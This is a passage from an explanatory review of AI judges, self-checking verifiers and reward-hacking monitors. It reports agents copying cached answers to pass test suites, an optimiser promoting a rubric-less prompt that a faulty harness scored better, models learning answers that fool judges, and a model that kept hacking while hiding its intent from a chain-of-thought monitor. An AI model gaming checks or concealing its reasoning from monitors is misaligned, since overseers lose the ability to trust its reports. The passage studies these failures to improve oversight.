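The remaining class is faulty software around the judge. In an early prototype of the second loop, the code judge's ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser then proposed a prompt in which a placeholder replaced the entire scoring rubric. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose and left out the rating fields. The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, could not read this output and silently entered a 3 for every rating. This lowered the average error to 0.92, so the loop promoted the prompt with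 no rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

Five invented ratings show how a constant can beat a real judge:

| Program | Human rating | Judge's rating | Judge's error | Error of a constant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

This judge ranks the programs correctly but rates each one a point too high. The constant has a lower average error, even though it cannot distinguish the best program from the worst. The constant with the lowest average error is always the median human rating, here 3, so a harness that replaces missing scores with a middling value can easily have a lower average error than a lenient judge. Either checking the rank order or counting unreadable output as a failure would have exposed the problem.

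*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a similar fault on another working platform. An AI judge was meant to block training sets that lacked diversity, but in the deployed configuration imbalance had no effect on its score, and no error message appeared. The paper recommends testing a check by removing the property it is supposed to measure and seeing whether the score changes. Wahi's optimiser ran a version of this test by accident, and the evaluation failed because its score improved when the rubric disappeared.

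### A perfect score from cached answers

In other early runs, the agents could read files, and their workspace contained saved results from previous evaluations. Some agents listed the folder, opened the results and copied the expected answer for the current case word for word. They passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite. Without the saved files and file tools, the same agent set-up passed 32, or 68.1%. On six suites, the runs that exploited the saved answers all scored 100%, while runs without access to them scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

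The 68% that Wahi calls true capability may be slightly too low, because the clean runs removed the agents' tools as well as the answers. In one clean baseline, some cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to open a file.

A badly written test case exposed the copying. It required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that, so an agent that passed the test had almost certainly seen the answer.

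### PROCTOR's separation of powers

Wahi responded with PROCTOR, a system in which no component can both propose a change and apply it. An Orchestrator holds all the tools and records, runs the evaluations and applies approved changes. Three models work without tools. A Critic diagnoses failures, an Optimizer drafts a small patch to the prompt, and a Teacher reviews the patch's text.

Let S be the current prompt, p a patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves. R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

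M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

meaning that both are 1, and keeps it after a new evaluation only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The mechanical checks reject any patch that adds more than one example, tells the agent to read files or run commands, breaks the prompt's format, or changes the required output. They usually also reject a patch with more than two edits. The Teacher cannot overrule them. The checks need almost no computation, whereas evaluating the largest suite used about 45 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

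Wahi calls this demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor". That is true of the Teacher but less true of the judges that help produce R. In the contract suites with free-form answers, an AI judge decides whether each case passes, and in the compliance suites an AI judge compares the agent's explanation with a reviewer's. A patch that fills explanations with terms the judge scores highly would raise R, and the Teacher would be the only check on it. Wrong labels would also make R inaccurate.

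The frozen held-out cases offer some protection. Before optimisation starts, the Orchestrator sets aside about a fifth of the cases and never shows them to the other components. It reads only the overall pass rate on them and warns if the training score improves while the held-out score does not, but the warning does not block the patch. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which a hidden set of cases decides whether to accept each change and a separate set measures the final result.

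On PROCTOR's largest suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the study's only defensible evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and Wahi notes that repeating an unchanged evaluation can change the result by one case. Seven of the ten suites have no held-out set because they have fewer than 20 cases.

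The full-stop case also inspired the canary, a planted test that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Zhong and colleagues' impossible programming tasks apply the same idea to a whole benchmark. A canary can reveal cheating by an unknown method, but only if the agent cheats on that test. If an agent copies answers on a random 10% of tests, one canary has a 10% chance of catching it, and 22 canaries have a 90% chance. The odds are probably better in practice, since agents tend to cheat more on tasks they cannot solve. An agent that recognised a canary could deliberately fail it, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

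### What PROCTOR caught and what it missed

Over roughly 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

Only nine of these are clearly bad changes that the system stopped, though Wahi counts them all that way. The placeholder entry is the deleted rubric, which Wahi says the loop promoted and a person caught. The two patches with too many examples followed the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples when the mechanical check allowed one. The impossible case appears to be the full-stop incident, which happened before the deliberate use of canaries.

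The Teacher had read and approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut a suite's score from 88.9% to 33.3%. Re-running the tests revealed the drops.

The Optimizer may still learn to win approval without improving its patch, because it can revise a rejected patch up to three times and remembers the Teacher's objections. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the extreme case where proposals can depend on the gate's decision and nothing limits them, any automatic gate must sometimes accept a bad change or miss a good one. The proof does not apply to suitably bounded systems, and limiting retries is one practical step towards such a system. PROCTOR's file and command check also recognises only known phrasings, and Wahi found no mechanical remedy for a judge that rates a typo as worse than an illegal contract term.

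Improving the judge's instructions helped little. The code judge initially matched the reference rating on 25 of 54 directories. After four rewrites of its rubric, it matched on between 23 and 25. Asking it to write its reasons before its score raised this to 28, which Wahi presents as the campaign's one real gain. The gain was only three directories in a single run, although the average error also fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

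Engineers supplied those reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. The study has one author, uses one family of models and suites of 9 to 100 cases, and has no public code or data. It does not compare PROCTOR with the same loop without safeguards, so it cannot show how much harm the system prevented. Its cases are good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but they provide little evidence of how often, as Wahi acknowledges.

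One advantage of prompt optimisation over training is that people can read the result. In a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi argues that this makes bad changes easier to find and undo, but that a short, readable edit can still have unexpected effects. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested the idea in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, using three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with delusions, but only when the user trusted AI uncritically. Optimised prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the hack openly, and removing those passages reduced hacking and raised the true reward. The test conditions were somewhat favourable, since in most runs the optimiser was told to look for hacks, and the model that cleaned the prompts was told which hack to remove. Readable prompts also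 help only if somebody reads them, and Wahi's loop promoted a prompt whose rubric was visibly missing.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wahi's loops had several faults at once, so it is hard to isolate the judge's part. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, isolated it by using school mathematics problems with known answers and hiding those answers from the judge. In a setup called self-play, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several solutions to each problem and judged them itself. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of solution it had accepted.

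After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 21% to 20%.

Zhou tested whether the answers or the judge had changed by having the original judge assess a smaller sample of wrong answers from before and after one round of training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The later answers were shorter and tidier, but their arithmetic was still wrong. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The answers had therefore become more convincing to AI judges without becoming more correct. The study did not test whether people also found them more convincing.

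The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. The share of wrong answers that a Llama model accepted rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that a Gemma model accepted rose from 76% to 92%. Even when three judges from different model families all had to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 44% to 65%.

Zhou's formula for the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy shows when this is most dangerous. If a is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, then

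gap = (1 − a)f − am.

With a = 0.20, f = 0.91 and m = 0.035, the gap is 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72, close to the 0.735 that Zhou measured. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, because a judge can overrate only wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, the gap is at most 10 percentage points.

In the headline result, Zhou kept accuracy near 20% by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy on similar problems was 84% and the gap was only about 9 points. Real systems face a larger risk on work that is difficult for them.

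The same result occurred on hard programming problems, without artificial limits or training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and kept the one its judge preferred. Compared with taking a single program, this increased the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%. The self-play result is less certain to recur, since it appeared in three of five training runs with a Gemma model.

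Zhou's judges were small, but current ones can be just as lenient when the question is vague. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had judges rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation was valid if changing the facts it named would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna gave 84% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct, and its ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones. It separated them almost perfectly when asked whether changing those facts would get the request approved. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, did much worse on the second question, so precise wording helps only if the judge can work out the answer.

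### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer first, then accept the other model's answer only if the two match. When the judge was prompted to solve the problem again while assessing the other answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer first cut this to 1.2%, even though the other answer was visible throughout. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself.

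That limit is useful only if the judge is good at the task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this with a standard judge from DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool, running on Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over twelve rounds, and the two best-scoring programs from each round were used as starting points for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge.

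One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the intervals 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, and the judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving it full marks. When the judge had to answer first, the number of high-scoring programs that failed hidden tests fell to zero in both runs.

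On a second task, reading durations from text, the judge's solution was wrong. Having the judge answer first raised the number of highly scored but faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's faulty solution, while the score was 0.99.

Developers can check for this beforehand by asking the judge to solve the task and running its answer through hidden tests, which cost Gozel a few pence per judge. The larger model was not always the better judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts and passed only four faulty programs, whereas Opus solved it in one of three. Gozel used only four small tasks, two of which showed no problem, and is founding a company that assesses evaluators. Even so, the finding that judges can do worse when they answer the task first agrees with Zhou's, where this happened to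 the weakest judge of code.

Where a correct answer already exists, developers can give it to the judge as a reference. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) examined how judges behave without one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer raised a judge's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, from 64.5% to 91.9%. But a reference helps only when there is a single acceptable answer. When there are many, as with a summary, it can lead the judge to reject correct work. A redrafted contract also has many acceptable versions, so neither reference answers nor answering first would fully protect loops like Wahi's.

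Giving the AI judge a few correct answers can still stabilise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts improved at first, then its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Supplying the judge with correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Developers who cannot remove a judge's flaws can try to predict which one a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) do this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by multiplying how often the model produces a kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model claims "this answer is correct" without showing working in 1% of its responses, and the judge accepts 90% of those. If the model also outputs a lone bracket in 4% of responses and the judge accepts 40% of those, the bracket earns more reward (1.6% of responses against 0.9%), so training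 should reinforce it first.

Lyu and colleagues taught a small model such tricks at different rates, then trained it against several judges. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it began with the trick that had the highest product. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only response in its group to earn any reward.

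## Can a judge be checked by another judge, or by itself?

A second AI model can check a judge's verdicts, but how much it helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Whatever fools the first judge may also fool the second, and a third judge that checks the second has the same problem. Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of wrong answers get past both, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, 20% still do.

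Leike, Krueger and colleagues took a more hopeful view in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed recursive reward modelling, in which each trained agent helps people evaluate the next, more capable one. The proposal assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. People stay involved at every step, but their share of the work shrinks. They left open whether one agent's small errors would lead to larger ones in the next.

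### Judges that share mistakes

In the run of Zhou's mathematics experiment that allows a test of independence, three judges from different model families all accepted the same wrong answer 55% of the time after training. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have done so 47% of the time. Most of the failure therefore came from how easily the answers fooled each judge separately, and the overlap in their mistakes made it somewhat worse. Overlap mattered more on programming problems, where three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

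Zhou then trained the model to win the approval of all three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. According to Zhou, all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible wrong answer wins more approval from each. Changing the voting rule does not help as long as an extra vote in favour can never hurt an answer.

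*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of a jury of three language models repeated Jev's mistake in 82 of them. No jury in the study was clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any dataset. This near-total agreement could also mean that some reference labels are wrong, in which case the juries are more accurate than these results suggest.

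### Checking the judge's reasoning

A second judge can also assess the first judge's reasons, a practice called meta-judging. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys four main designs.

In one design, several models score each judgment, combine their scores by averaging, voting or discussion, and discard any judgment below a threshold. According to the survey, this raised precision, the share of retained judgments that are correct, by more than 15% on the JudgeBench benchmark. A strict filter can raise precision partly by retaining fewer judgments, and the test pool contained only 350. In a related design, the meta-judge reads several judgments and either picks the best or writes its own verdict. It was about as consistent as a single judge and modestly less likely to favour an answer because of its position.

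The other two designs train the judge. In Self-Rationalization, a model writes several judgments of the same answer and learns to prefer the better ones. Its explanations won 62% of comparisons. In Meta-Rewarding, one model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgments. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, but an AI judge decides those wins. The trained judge also gave too many high scores, and its gains in agreement with people shrank in later rounds. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacked models share similar biases, so meta-judging mostly checks judgments for consistency rather than truth.

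Asking a model to review its own verdict can reduce accuracy. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested this on 534 hand-labelled examples of harmful content, factual errors and similar problems. Six models judged the examples, then reread their own reasoning and corrected any mistakes they found. Scores fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. GPT-4o's fell by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the smallest models' fell more. These models are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed. The review also added no new information, since the same model was reading the same text again.

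### What expert labels add

Reviewing a judge's reasons works better if the reviewer has learned from experts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier's reward depended on matching an expert's score, so it could be rewarded for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if the faults it listed were invented.

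Experts therefore scored the verifier's critiques too, and the team trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The verifier's new reward was

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format checks the layout, R_score measures how close the score is to the expert's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. The right score with an invented fault now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, provided the meta-verifier notices. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier supplied these ratings as well as the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier likes.

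The same team also trained a model to assess its own proofs. An earlier version, when asked to write and assess a proof in one response, tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team then based 76% of the reward on the proof's quality and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 by scoring it 0, but earns nothing by scoring it 1. A good proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The verifier determines which proofs count as good, so a flawed proof can still earn full marks if the verifier misses the flaws.

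Human grading of the final system is stronger evidence. Mathematical experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The system used a large amount of computation to write, check and revise those proofs, so the score does not isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

Shao and colleagues note that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Recursive reward modelling makes the same kind of assumption on a larger scale. In the last two rounds of training, the team used this difference to label new proofs without people. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and a fault counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed faults got full marks. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgments.

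This method can reject an invented fault, but it cannot confirm a fault that no critique mentions. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset in which humans rate AI judges' critiques of coding and customer-service agents, has the same limit. It covers only the errors that the judges flagged, so it can measure their false alarms but not the errors they missed. Missed errors matter more for reward hacking, because a hack succeeds when the judge approves it.

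### Training a judge on its own assessments

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside labels in the training reward. The method, developed at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Meituan, uses one language model in two roles, a judge and a checker. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. It does this eight times for each item. The checker, a copy of the same model, then rates the reasoning in each attempt, and training makes the higher-rated attempts more likely. Only the judge is trained directly, but the checker receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

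In an early version, the checker also answered yes or no. For each criterion, it said whether the judge had decided correctly, and the reward was the share of yes answers. This reward rose while the judge's accuracy stalled. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as

S = aU + bB + noise,

where U is the true quality of the judge's reasoning, B is the model's bias towards saying yes, and a and b are the weights of the two influences. In a made-up case with a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and both U and B at 0.5, the reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If B rises to 1 and U stays the same, the reward rises to 0.7 although the reasoning is no better. Because the judge and the checker share weights, training that makes the judge say yes more often can do the same to the checker.

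The remedy was to have the checker give one overall score from 0 to 4. A stronger tendency to say yes no longer translates directly into a higher reward. The two versions changed as follows between steps 10 and 100 of training:

| Checker's output | Reward (0 to 1) | Judge's yes answers | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each criterion | +0.233 | +6.1 points | +0.1 points |
| One score from 0 to 4 | +0.172 | −1.2 points | +6.3 points |

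The reward rose in both versions, so a developer who watched only the reward could not have told which judge was improving.

The comparison supports the new design more strongly than the explanation. Like GRPO, the training method cancels any leniency that applies equally to every attempt at an item, so part of the reward inflation may have been a side effect of the growing bias rather than its cause. The instructions for the 0-to-4 score asked the checker to consider how clearly the judge explained its decisions, which may also have helped. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the new score removes every shortcut.

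Because the checker reads everything the judge writes, a judge could also try the cruder trick of inserting a fake final score for the checker to copy. To prevent this, a fixed program rejects any output containing the markers reserved for the checker's score, much as PROCTOR's mechanical checks reject forbidden patches.

### When to stop

Training still went wrong eventually. Late in the run, the checker gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4 and occasionally made up quotations to justify a high score. To decide which version of the model to keep, Liu and colleagues built a validation set of 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria. AI models drafted the correct verdicts and people verified them. Every ten steps for the two smaller models, and every five for the largest, the researchers calculated

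V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on this set and e is the checker's average error, as a fraction of its four-point range. If the judge decides half the criteria correctly, the checker should give it a 2. A checker that gives it a 3 has an error of 1/4, or 0.25.

The checker's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores. If each score can be off by 0.1, the difference can be off by 0.2.

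In an invented example, the judge's accuracy is 0.80 and the checker's error is 0.10, so V = (0.80 + 1.80) / 3 ≈ 0.867. Later, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.84 but the checker's error grows to 0.20, so V falls to (0.84 + 1.60) / 3 ≈ 0.813. The developers should stop training and keep the earlier version, even though the later judge is more accurate on this set, because a less reliable checker is an early sign that the judge may be getting worse at other work.

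This happened with Qwen3.5-9B, the study's main model. V peaked at about 0.74 at step 130 and fell to about 0.70 by step 200. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for CheckEval, where it shows correlation with human ratings of summaries.

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria in the validation set | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria for the same prompts | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
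| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| RubricBench (choosing between answers) | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |
| CheckEval (summaries) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Only the first row kept improving after step 130. Anyone who chose the version with the highest accuracy in that row would have kept step 180, which beat the untrained model on only two of the four outside tests. The version from step 130 beat the untrained model on all four.

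The case for V over plain accuracy is weaker for the other two models. For Gemma-4-E4B, both methods selected step 160. For Qwen3.6-27B, the last version did about as well as the selected one on most outside tests and better on RubricBench (81.9% against 80.6%).

### How much the judges improved

On the human-verified validation set, accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.2 for Gemma-4-E4B and 3.9 for Qwen3.6-27B. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the same set determined which version to keep. All three models also improved on all four outside tests, which played no part in that choice. On the three outside tests that measure accuracy, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 3.7 points.

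The trained 9-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the untrained 27-billion-parameter one on every test except CheckEval, where it remained well behind. A developer who can run the larger model could get most of this benefit without recursive training.

The trained judge was also more useful than the untrained one for training another model. Liu and colleagues had the trained judge choose the better of two answers to each question, then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on those choices. The larger model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 80.9% to 81.5%. When it was trained on the untrained judge's choices instead, its score fell to 79.0%. GPQA has known answers, so these scores do not depend on another judge's opinion. The improvement over no extra training is small, however.

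The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with other checkers to find out whether the checker needs to change along with the judge. The table gives the results for the best version from each run.

| Checker | Validation set | HealthBench | RubricBench | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 60.8 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 0.422 |
| Copy updated at every step | 73.7 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 0.441 |
| Frozen copy of the original model | 62.7 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 0.442 |
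| Fixed 27B model | 73.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 0.471 |

The updated copy clearly beat the frozen one on the validation set and RubricBench. This agrees with the argument in *JarvisEvo* that a fixed judge becomes a worse guide as the model it trains changes. But the fixed 27B checker did better than the updated copy on RubricBench and CheckEval, and much worse on HealthBench, where it left the judge less accurate than before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge and checker that develop together outperform an outside checker, but these results are mixed.

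Another run rewarded the judge only for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Validation accuracy reached 65.3% and then fell to 56.5%, below the untrained model's 60.8%. This is an example of the problem Silva and colleagues describe, that a model can agree with itself more and more while becoming less accurate.

JarvisEvo's evaluator loop trains directly on human-checked scores, whereas RECURSE never uses its human-verified labels in the reward. RECURSE needs far fewer human labels, but it still relies on them to determine when training has gone too far.

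### A judge that commits to its own answer

Zhou's remedy, commit-first judging, makes the judge answer first so that it has an independent answer to compare with the one it is grading. The judge should then accept wrong answers at a rate no higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. When it solved the problems again without committing first, it accepted wrong answers at about ten times that rate, so the answer in front of it must have influenced its supposedly independent work.

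Zhou also took the training reward from a judge that solved the problems without seeing the other model's answers. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, while the reward based on plausibility had become badly inflated. The trustworthy reward kept the score from misleading the researchers, but the trained model's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

But Gozel's duration-reading task showed in September 2026 that a judge of this kind carries its own errors into its verdicts. The method's weak point becomes the judge's competence instead of the answer's presentation.

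Gozel also examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Of the 24 settings for tasks where the method makes sense, none has the judge commit first. Nine have it work through the problem with the other answer already in view, which Zhou found ineffective. Teams often modify these defaults, so the census does not show how many working products have this weakness. The nine settings share a typing error, which shows that they descend from the same original prompt. Installing several popular tools therefore would not necessarily provide independent checks, even if the tools ran different models.

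### Why the chain needs an anchor

A chain of judges cannot detect a mistake that all of them share. If a judge and its checker both had the misconception Gozel observed about touching intervals, every score would be as high as if they were right. A test with the correct answer or a person who knew the rule would expose the error.

Recursion can extend a limited supply of such outside checks. Shao and colleagues used expert scores on a sample of proofs and critiques to label later proofs automatically. Liu and colleagues used 100 verified prompts to select a better judge from a much longer training run. In both cases, people supplied information about what was correct, and the models applied it to more cases than people could have reviewed.

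But a small anchor can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the judge and checker share a blind spot that affects 1% of items. The chance that 100 randomly chosen validation prompts include none of those items is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even if one appears, it will barely change an average over the whole set. The main RECURSE run used 32 items at each of 200 steps, so about 64 of its 6,400 training items would fall in the blind spot, and each could reinforce the mistake.

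Reusing the same validation set also risks selecting a version that merely suits those 100 prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and therefore report results on separate tests. New examples from the system's latest work would give people a better chance of finding errors that have appeared since they built the original set, but someone who knows the right answer would have to label each one.

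## How well do monitors catch reward hacking?

A monitor reads the record of how an agent did its work, while a judge grades the finished work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger reasoning model as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught the stronger model's hacks because that model often wrote down its plan to cheat. Reading the reasoning worked far better than reading only the actions and outputs. The researchers then trained the stronger model with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, the model still hacked, but its reasoning no longer mentioned the intention.

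Later research has mostly measured how well monitors perform without such training, and how much monitors depend on an agent's reasoning, which the agent may not write down.

### What a monitor can read

The final output is the easiest evidence to collect, and it is enough to catch some hacks, such as many of the hard-coded answers in *EvilGenie*. But correct output does not show where the answers came from. When o3 copied log records from the grader's index, they looked the same as records an honest agent would have found.

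An agent's actions, meaning its tool calls and their results, would reveal that copying, but they are less useful for working out why an agent did something. When Google's coding agent deleted a test script, the command alone was not enough to tell whether the agent was cheating or tidying up.

The chain of thought can settle such cases if the agent explains itself. But a monitor that relied only on stated rationales would have missed more than a quarter of the hacking episodes in which Thaman could see the reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects hacks that don't appear in the chain of thought by measuring how much reasoning a model needs before it can give an answer that earns the reward. A model that has found the answer in its prompt needs very little, even if it goes on to write a lot. The method worked on mathematics and programming tasks, both when the loophole was in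 the prompt and when it was in the reward model.

A monitor can also read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it writes. *HackTrace* (2026) describes a detector that reads the activations a coding model already produces while generating a program. This takes about as much computation as generating one more token, and the warning can arrive before the model finishes its turn. The detector was the most accurate in the study among those that did not need an extra pass by a language model. It had to be trained on attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. The tests also had to control for the problem the model was working on, because a detector could otherwise do well just by recognising problems that invite cheating. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

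### How much the reasoning adds

Most monitors give each run a suspicion score, and people choose a threshold above which a run triggers an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of hacks that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate runs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random hack higher than a random legitimate run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two hacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two legitimate runs score 0.6 and 0.1, the hack scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

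In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) used these measures to find out how much worse a monitor performs when it cannot read the agent's reasoning. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to look for ways to pass each task's check without solving the task as intended. Agents could hack 331 of the tasks. The dataset, released in April 2026, contains 3,632 hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 62% of them, the agent's solution passed every test but contained no real logic.

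GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor. It rated three versions of each hack, along with 2,352 legitimate solutions.

| What the monitor read | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions, with reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC falls only slightly, but the share of hacks the monitor misses at this threshold rises from 18% to 56%. The measures differ because the AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all legitimate runs. A monitor with that many false alarms would be unusable, so performance at a low false positive rate matters more.

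The legitimate runs have the same average suspicion score, 0.178, in all three comparisons, which suggests that the researchers removed the reasoning only from the hacks. A real actions-only monitor would also read legitimate runs without their reasoning, and might find it harder to recognize some of them as legitimate. The 44% is therefore an estimate of how much evidence is lost when the reasoning is removed from the hacks, and a less certain guide to how well an actions-only monitor would perform in deployment.

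The hacks also came from agents that had been told to hack. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which monitors trained on such hacks often failed to recognise hacks that arose during RL.

When the monitor saw only the agents' actions, it was best at detecting GPT-5.4's hacks (AUC 0.95) and worst at detecting Gemini's (0.88). Bercovich and colleagues suggest that some models' hacks are easier to see in their actions. But the monitor was also GPT-5.4, so it may just be better at detecting its own behaviour.

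### Why most alarms can be false

When hacking is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 200 (2%) are hacks and 9,800 are legitimate. With access to the agent's full reasoning, the monitor in *Terminal Wrench* would catch 82% of the hacks, or 164, and wrongly flag 5% of the legitimate runs, or 490. About one in four of its 654 alarms would be correct. With access to only the agent's actions, it would catch 88 hacks and raise the same 490 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven would be correct.

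If p is the share of runs that are hacks, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For half the alarms to be right at p = 0.02 and t = 0.82, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.7%. The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on how often the agent hacks. It is about 11% for an agent that hacks in 0.8% of runs, the rate Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 94% for one that hacks in half of its runs, as Grok 4.7 did. If a company switches to an agent that hacks less often, a smaller share of its monitor's alarms will therefore be right, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

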